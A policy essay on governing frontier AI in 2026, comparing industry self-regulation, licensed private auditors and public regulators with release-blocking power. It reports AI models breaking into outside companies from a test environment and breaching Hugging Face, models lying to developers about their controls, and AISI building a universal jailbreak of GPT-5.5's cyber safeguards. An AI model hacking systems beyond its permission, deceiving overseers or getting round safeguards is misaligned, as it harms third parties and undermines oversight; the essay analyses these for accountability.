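1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
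2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and said it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

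The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and the signatories left open who would choose the auditors and what standards they would apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the pledge for relying on the words "believe" and "should". That is slightly unfair, because the signatories also write, near the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The harder problem is that "robust" controls could mean almost anything, so a breach would be difficult to prove. A company that lied to the public about its controls might face a deception case, but under laws that predate the accord.

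Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Two weeks earlier Amodei had asked for a law requiring outside audits, and Altman and Musk had said they agreed, according to Nautilus. So the leaders of three of the six companies had recently supported going further than the accord does. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters already knew voluntary promises would not be enough.

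### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis wanted the AI equivalent running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

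The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. Its developer would voluntarily share it, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The testers would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. At first the body would design these tests with the developers. Later it would write secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

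Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This could apply to Chinese models and open models too, which partly answers the worry that rules would only hold back American companies. Models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt, which answers much of Li's concern. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Nadella both praised the idea.

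Hassabis's proposal would give outsiders much more work than the accord would. Under the accord, an outside auditor would check whether the company's controls work, which may include running some of the tests. The company would still set the pass mark, judge the model and decide what to do about a failure. Hassabis's body would begin by running tests and advising. In its final form, it would also set the pass mark and judge the result, and a model that failed could not enter the American market. At that stage, industry funding would be the main reason to call it self-regulation.

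### Who would gain from regulation

Many defenders of self-regulation also warn of regulatory capture and suspect that the largest developers want oversight for selfish reasons. Audits, security staff and legal advice cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has called the developers' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

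The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* reports that LeCun has called "capture and centralised control of AI" the biggest danger, because a handful of companies' systems would then determine what information people see. Rules that only those companies could afford to follow would make this more likely.

Bengio replies that slowing down would cost the large companies a lot of money. They have spent enormous sums on models that they need to sell, so greed would be a strange reason to ask for a slowdown.

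This is a good answer to people who think every call for caution is a trick, but it is less convincing for routine compliance. If audits cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The larger company might willingly pay that much to be rid of the smaller one. Even a slowdown could suit the leading companies if it bound everyone equally and so kept challengers from catching up.

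Exempting small developers removes much of the problem, but it does not help a company that has just reached the frontier and lacks the revenue and legal staff of its established competitors.

Self-regulation doesn't avoid capture either. Under the accord, six large companies meet to write standards for their industry. AI Central argues that if Congress later made those standards law, the signatories would have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to. A body that the industry funds and staffs is at risk of capture from the start, whereas a public regulator may come to serve the industry after some years. Hassabis proposes a body under federal oversight, with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. That would help if those members could outvote the companies, but his proposal doesn't specify how many seats they would have or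 who would appoint them.

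## The case for licensed private auditors

Some people agree with Bengio that developers shouldn't judge themselves but doubt that a government agency could keep up with the technology. They would give the work to private experts outside the industry. The government would decide what results it wants, license organisations to check whether developers achieve them, and supervise those organisations.

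Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their case for licensed private auditors on the incidents of summer 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and no outside institution could have required it to. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a weaker one that auditors would have caught the problem, since Anthropic had full access to its own logs and still missed it for months.

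### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works like this:

1. The government chooses the outcomes it wants and leaves the methods open. In banking, for example, it could set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers.
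2. Private organisations, for profit or not, turn those outcomes into technical requirements and ways of checking them. Hadfield and Clark call these organisations private regulators.
3. The government licenses several private regulators in each field, after each has shown that its approach achieves the outcomes.
4. A company buys regulatory services from one of them, and that private regulator then regulates the company directly.
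5. The government keeps checking the results. A private regulator that can no longer show that it achieves the outcomes loses its licence.

Suppose the government decides that an untrained person must not be able to get a working cyberattack out of a public model. One private regulator might pay hackers to try, while another builds an automated attacker. The government doesn't have to know in advance which method is better. If the automated attacker finds the same holes in a day that the hackers find in a month, developers will prefer the regulator that uses it, and the other will have to improve. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will draw money and talent into inventing better checks, which a ministry with a fixed budget and rulebook would struggle to do.

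They add that private regulators would not compete on quality, meaning how far they achieve public goals, because all must achieve the required outcomes to keep their licences. Competition would then be harmless, since it would affect only price, speed and convenience. Most of the dispute over private auditors is about whether this is true.

Private regulation also depends on developers needing a licensed regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that the government is strong enough to make every developer work with at least one before deploying an advanced system. It also raises the question of whether people will leave AI companies to found regulators or existing institutions will divide the market among themselves. The number of customers also matters. With only six frontier companies, a private regulator that loses one loses a sixth of all possible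 clients, so it has a strong reason not to displease any of them.

### Fathom's version

Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, has promoted a similar scheme built on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises the scheme in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which argues against it. The government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses the IVOs. Developers can choose whether to join. Those that do must get a certificate from a licensed IVO, and in return they gain partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability. An IVO can lose its licence if it fails to ensure that the standards are met.

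In Hadfield and Clark's design, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Scholl points out that Fathom's IVO can only grant or refuse a certificate. If it refuses, it probably loses the developer's fees.

The liability protection is meant to attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but if a certified model causes harm, the victims may find it harder to win damages than if the model had not been certified. This is a fair exchange if the IVO's careful work made the harm less likely, but if the IVO was lax, the public has lost some of the protection of the courts and gained little in return.

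Freedman argues more broadly that IVOs would separate technical questions from political ones. Elected governments would choose how much safety to require, and experts would establish whether a model provides it. This fits Bengio's view that society should decide how much risk to accept. Scholl replies that facts can become political even when experts establish them, and gives vaccines as an example. He is probably right that a finding against a large American company would become a political fight. But so would a government agency's finding, so this is a poor reason to prefer an agency to an IVO.

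### What a frontier audit would cover

Proposals for regulatory markets and IVOs mostly address who would employ the auditors. The most detailed account of what the auditors would do is a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, including Bengio. Several of the other authors work for organisations that could sell audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they have both experience of the work and an interest in what the paper recommends.

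They want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, where the system makes errors or pursues the wrong goal and hurts its user or someone else
- information security, including theft of the model or of users' data
- social effects that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm

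For each one, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This scope is wider than that of most safety frameworks.

Some proponents of private auditing want auditors to examine the whole company, partly to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about everything. For instance, a model may refuse every dangerous request in testing while the company stores its weights on a badly protected server. The audit would therefore cover the company's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records and staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict nondisclosure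 agreement.

An audit can be thorough or superficial, and readers of its report need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides | The system has the properties claimed for it, provided the company's information is right | Yes; this is the best of current practice |
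| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's practices as well as its systems support its claims, though deception remains possible | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Verifies directly much of what a Level 2 auditor would accept, across the company's systems and processes | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
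| 4 | Takes as little as possible on trust | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet |

They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and Level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. So for some years, even a good audit would not rule out the possibility that the company had lied. They also want developers, governments and donors to pay for research and trials that would make Levels 3 and 4 possible.

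### One developer, two audits

A hypothetical developer called Alder is about to release a new model. Alder claims that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that its weights are well protected against theft, and that nobody inside the company may use a new model until a safety committee approves it.

In a Level 1 audit, Alder gives the auditor access to its model, its test results and some time with its safety staff. The auditor writes new tests, because a company may choose tests that its model does well on. Alder reported that the model helped with 1 attack in 200, but the auditor finds that it helps with 4 in 200. Alder may correct factual errors in the draft report, and it shows that one of the four was a harmless classroom exercise. In the final report, the auditor gives the figure as 3 in 200 and concludes that the safeguards are good but somewhat weaker than Alder claimed.

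The auditor has assumed that customers will get the version it tested and that Alder handed over all its results. The auditor has read Alder's policies on theft and internal use but can say little about whether anyone follows them.

In a Level 2 audit, the auditor also reads the committee's minutes, checks the security arrangements, interviews engineers and sees how Alder has divided its computing power among projects. The computing records include a large job that doesn't match any model the committee has approved. An engineer explains that a programming team has been using a stronger, unreleased model for six weeks. The auditor reports that Alder has broken its own rule, even though there is no problem with the public model. A Level 1 audit in the same week could have missed this.

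Level 2 would still have failed if Alder's managers had falsified the computing records, or had run the secret model on rented machines and told the engineers to keep quiet.

Either report could soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If Alder retrained its model two weeks later, the figure of 3 in 200 would lapse, while the findings about the committee might hold for longer. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep audits with reviews after major releases or accidents and automatic monitoring of things that change daily.

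The cost of auditing rises with each level. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers would benefit in return, because businesses and government departments could rely on one shared audit instead of investigating each model themselves, and insurers would have data to set prices. But if only some developers took part, the careful ones would bear the cost while the public remained exposed to the rest. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, therefore supports required audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

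### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to put IVOs into American federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its July text provides for two different checks by outsiders.

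A frontier developer would count as "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

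A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. A developer that had spent $12 billion but earned only $3 billion would be exempt from this second check, however capable its models were.

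An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would submit a plan that describes its tests and other methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that

- submitted a misleading plan or seriously departed from it
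- lost its independence
- let its methods become obsolete
- failed in its other duties under the bill
- verified models that turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out

The last of these is the bill's version of holding verifiers accountable for outcomes. It gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

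The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not withhold it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If officials thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would review them.

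This arrangement is much stronger than the White House accord, but its penalties do not expressly cover a developer that reads an IVO's recommendations and honestly reports that it won't follow them. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misreporting its own response. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory, and an IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. A wide range of ordinary bad practice falls between those cases. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but named this gap as its priority for improvement, asking for ways to make companies fix problems early.

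The standard is also looser than the talk of outcomes suggests. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would probably save 1,000 lives through medical research but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The average toll is 10 deaths, so on a simple calculation the model passes easily. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly if the accident could kill them. Unless the Under Secretary's rules settle such questions, the IVO will have to, and a private organisation will be deciding how much risk the public should bear, a choice Freedman wanted to leave to government.

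Unlike Fathom's original scheme, the bill gives liability protection to the verifier. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could destroy it. But this immunity also covers carelessness, so the threat of losing their licence would be almost the only thing keeping IVOs careful.

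Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Others doubt that the licensing system would work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does little to set up the office meant to supervise IVOs. Writing from the accounting profession, Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verifiers and records made at the time of the events. The bill would make companies and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but an IVO couldn't examine a decision made before it arrived if nobody had recorded it.

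The bill is also changing. On 19 November one of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new audit-related duties on developers. Trahan had not released the full revised text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

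### Illinois and California

States have moved faster. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026).

California took a different course with two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Both laws deal with the quality of audits and auditors, and neither requires developers in general to buy an audit. They would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, though a law can set a later date for particular duties.

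The registry may matter more than it seems to, because those who want audits can't easily tell a competent AI auditor from an incompetent one. Illinois requires audits, and customers or insurers may come to ask for them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states, which could mean they expect the audits to be easy or would like their competitors to face the same ones.

### Scholl's objection

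Scholl thinks that a market in auditors will fail even if everyone in it is honest. The developer chooses and pays its IVO, and since any licensed IVO will do, it will pick the quickest, cheapest and least troublesome one. An IVO that insists on an extra month of testing loses the client to one that doesn't, so over time all IVOs' standards fall towards the minimum the government will accept. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

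In many markets buyers would resist this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire could endanger them. But much of the danger from AI falls on people who are not customers. A bank that buys an AI system has good reason to care whether it leaks the bank's data, but much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. The bank might regard a light audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Among the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audited, buyers would therefore reward strictness mainly on unintended behaviour and information security, and least on misuse.

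Hadfield and Clark would answer that a private regulator can keep its licence only if it achieves the required outcomes. This works if the government can see the outcomes. It can count road deaths every year, but AI catastrophes are rare, and by the time one occurs it is too late to find out which regulator was lax.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a strict IVO keeps each client's chance of a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, while a lax one that is faster and cheaper lets it reach 1%. Each has five clients for three years, or 15 client-years. If the risks are independent, the strict IVO has a 98.5% chance of a clean record (0.999^15) and the lax one has an 86% chance (0.99^15). The government would most likely see two clean records, even though the lax IVO allowed ten times the risk.

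The government would therefore have to judge IVOs by something more common than catastrophes, such as small incidents, near misses or weaknesses that a second examiner finds. The FRONTIER Act allows some of this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and could revoke a licence because a verified model was inadequately protected, without waiting for a disaster. Scholl's objection, which is very strong against a scheme that only counts disasters, is weaker against one with frequent re-examination. But the re-examiners would need to know nearly as much as the auditors, and a large part of the case for private auditors was that such people are hard to find in government.

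### Supervising and paying the auditors

Brundage and colleagues share much of this worry. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. If it sometimes repeated an audit and published the differences, a lax auditor would risk exposure within months. It could also pay private-sector salaries, which would help with the shortage of experts in government, though it would compete with developers and auditors for the same few people.

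They would also require cooling-off periods before a developer's former employees could audit it and before auditors could work for a developer. Moves from auditor to developer are more worrying, because an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI this year. But Freedman and Hadfield acknowledge that most of the expertise is still inside the developers. A two-year ban on moving from a developer to an auditor would keep out many of the people new audit firms most need. A sensible compromise would be a short ban on moving from developer to auditor and a longer one on moving from auditor to developer, perhaps with a rule that former employees may audit any company except their old one.

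Neither measure changes who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying, such as a common fund that all developers pay into and an independent body uses to hire an auditor for each of them. The FRONTIER Act already includes a small fee of this kind, which large developers would pay to cover the cost of registering them, but a very large developer would still hire its own IVO.

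Random assignment would go furthest. If a lottery decided which IVO examined which developer, leniency would win no clients. Scholl objects that thoroughness would win none either, so the competition that was supposed to produce better tests would disappear. That is true of a simple lottery, but the body that runs the fund could give more work to IVOs whose findings can be replicated and less to those that miss things. IVOs would then still compete, but for the fund's approval instead of the developers'. This scheme would be much closer to a public regulator with private contractors than to the market that Hadfield and Clark first described.

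## The case for a public regulator that can block a model

An auditor can refuse a certificate and a government tester can report a serious fault, but in most places the developer may still release the model. Supporters of a public regulator think that checking is worth little unless somebody outside the company can act on a failure. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in asking the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, arguing that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

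### The release of GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave two versions to CAISI, the American government's testing body, and to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). One version was close to the final product, and the other refused fewer requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises what the two bodies found.

AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of its expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five tries, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The system card reports one success in ten attempts. AISI's own figure, published a week later, was two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Only Anthropic's Mythos had completed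 the attack before, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defences, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-guarded company. But GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, and an attacker with more money might get further.

Because the model could attack networks, public safety depended on its safeguards. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model examines them and blocks dangerous answers. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration error.

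OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers who had attacked the safeguards. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that their campaigns had found and verified. That is reassuring about known attacks, but AISI had just shown that skilled people could find a new one in an afternoon. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company went ahead. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should be the one to decide.

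Nobody had the authority to make OpenAI send a working version of GPT-5.5 and wait while AISI attacked it again, which would probably have taken days. A regulator could have required this without proving that the model was dangerous.

The release also shortened the head start that Anthropic had tried to give defenders by restricting access to Mythos. Anthropic had expected six to eighteen months to pass before another company released a model with similar hacking abilities, but OpenAI released one within weeks. OpenAI's policy of wide release with safeguards may have been the better one, since defenders could use GPT-5.5 too. But the two companies made opposite decisions about a danger to everyone else's computers, and OpenAI's less cautious decision determined how much time defenders got.

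### Who can stop a release

Public authority over AI developers ranges from requiring them to publish documents to blocking a model. The last two rows of the table describe proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who judges | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | The developer |
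| European AI Act and code of practice | The developer, and in many cases an outside evaluator | The developer, though the European Commission can make its own evaluation | The developer beforehand; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| CAISI and AISI agreements | The institute, if the developer agrees | The developer, with the institute's findings | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, by refusing approval |
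| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, against its own standards | The Secretary of Commerce |

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report the most serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also report when a model lies to them during testing about how well its controls are working, if the lie materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This reporting duty is the first of its kind in the world. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener.

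New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. When both laws were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described them as part of a shift from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also include deception by the model. A developer that stops an escaped model before it hurts anyone may therefore have nothing to report, although a regulator would most like to study such near misses.

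Neither law would have changed much about GPT-5.5. California can seek a penalty if a developer releases a model without the sufficient safeguards its framework promises. But OpenAI's advisory group had found the safeguards sufficient, so the state would have had to convince a court that this judgment broke OpenAI's own rules.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state should set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, the co-inventor of regulatory markets, was among the advisers. Her involvement suggests private auditors and a public power to stop a model can be part of the same system.

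### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model whose risks the developer has already assessed.
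- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves developers from paying for the same test twice, but the developer makes the comparison. The second is hard to avoid while good evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule most where outside expertise is hardest to find. Even when an evaluator does test the model, the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

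The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

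Developers do not need a licence before release, so the Commission would normally act afterwards. This could work fairly well for a model like GPT-5.5, which runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off or tighten its safeguards within hours. It would hardly work for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded. If Europe wants to control open-weight models, it needs a check before release.

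### CAISI and AISI

Britain founded AISI in 2023. The American institute followed in February 2024, and that August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The Trump administration later reorganised the institute as CAISI, which now describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government (Hatheway).

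An institute that needs a developer's permission to test a model can do nothing if the developer ignores the findings, sends the wrong version or stops cooperating. It also has a reason not to embarrass the developer, but this is a smaller weakness, since AISI depends on developers and still made its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 public.

The two institutes also formed rather different impressions of GPT-5.5's hacking skills. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a network attack that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. Both institutes can be right, because they ran different tests, but a regulator would have to decide in advance which kind of result is enough to delay a release.

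In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also think a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, Congress is choosing between written and unwritten government power over releases. That strengthens the case for a statute, because a company can challenge a written rule in court and the public can read it.

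### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Bengio had made the same argument for SB 1047.

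The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The government would set standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. There would also be civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

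Testing before internal deployment is important because a release licence alone would not have covered the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight over research. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. People who want CAISI to be able to fail a model in a test may reasonably hesitate to give it this much larger power.

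A third bill would create a power to stop a model, but it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

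Some developers now ask for a regulator of this kind. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar thinks this is far too weak and wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

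### Too few experts

A regulator that cannot test a model competently will either approve every model or block models at random. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a release gate run by CAISI would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

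The same paper also contains a good reply. There are only about five frontier labs, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Suppose each lab releases six important models a year and a team needs a month to test each one. That makes 30 team-months, which three teams could cover. Testing every internal version as well would take several times as many people, so the SAFE AI Act would be much harder to staff than a licence for release.

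The regulator could also need less expertise than the developer if, as Bengio proposed in 2023, the developer has to prove that its model is safe. In April, AISI knew that it had not been able to check the final safeguards, and a regulator in that position would not need rare expertise to refuse approval until the test was complete.

### Too slow

Congress is slow. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on AI on 4 June 2026 and split it into 11 bills, because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, and he can veto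 bills.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, its main rules would start in September 2028. Less than four months after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold. The draft partly addresses this delay by giving the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Those powers would help against an obvious danger, but without the new standards and evaluators, the Secretary would have little basis for judging a doubtful case like GPT-5.5.

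The regulator may also take too long to decide. A law could reduce delays by giving officials a fixed time, say 30 days, to approve the model, reject it or explain what evidence is missing. Automatic approval at the deadline would be a mistake, because a company could then gain by handing over its evidence late.

### Political interference

An official who can block an unsafe model can also block one for other reasons. The American government's treatment of British testers is the clearest evidence. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then kept Britain's AISI from reviewing its new Mythos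 5.1 and gave no explanation. The administration had evidently shut out what NDTV Profit calls the best-funded agency that regularly tests these models.

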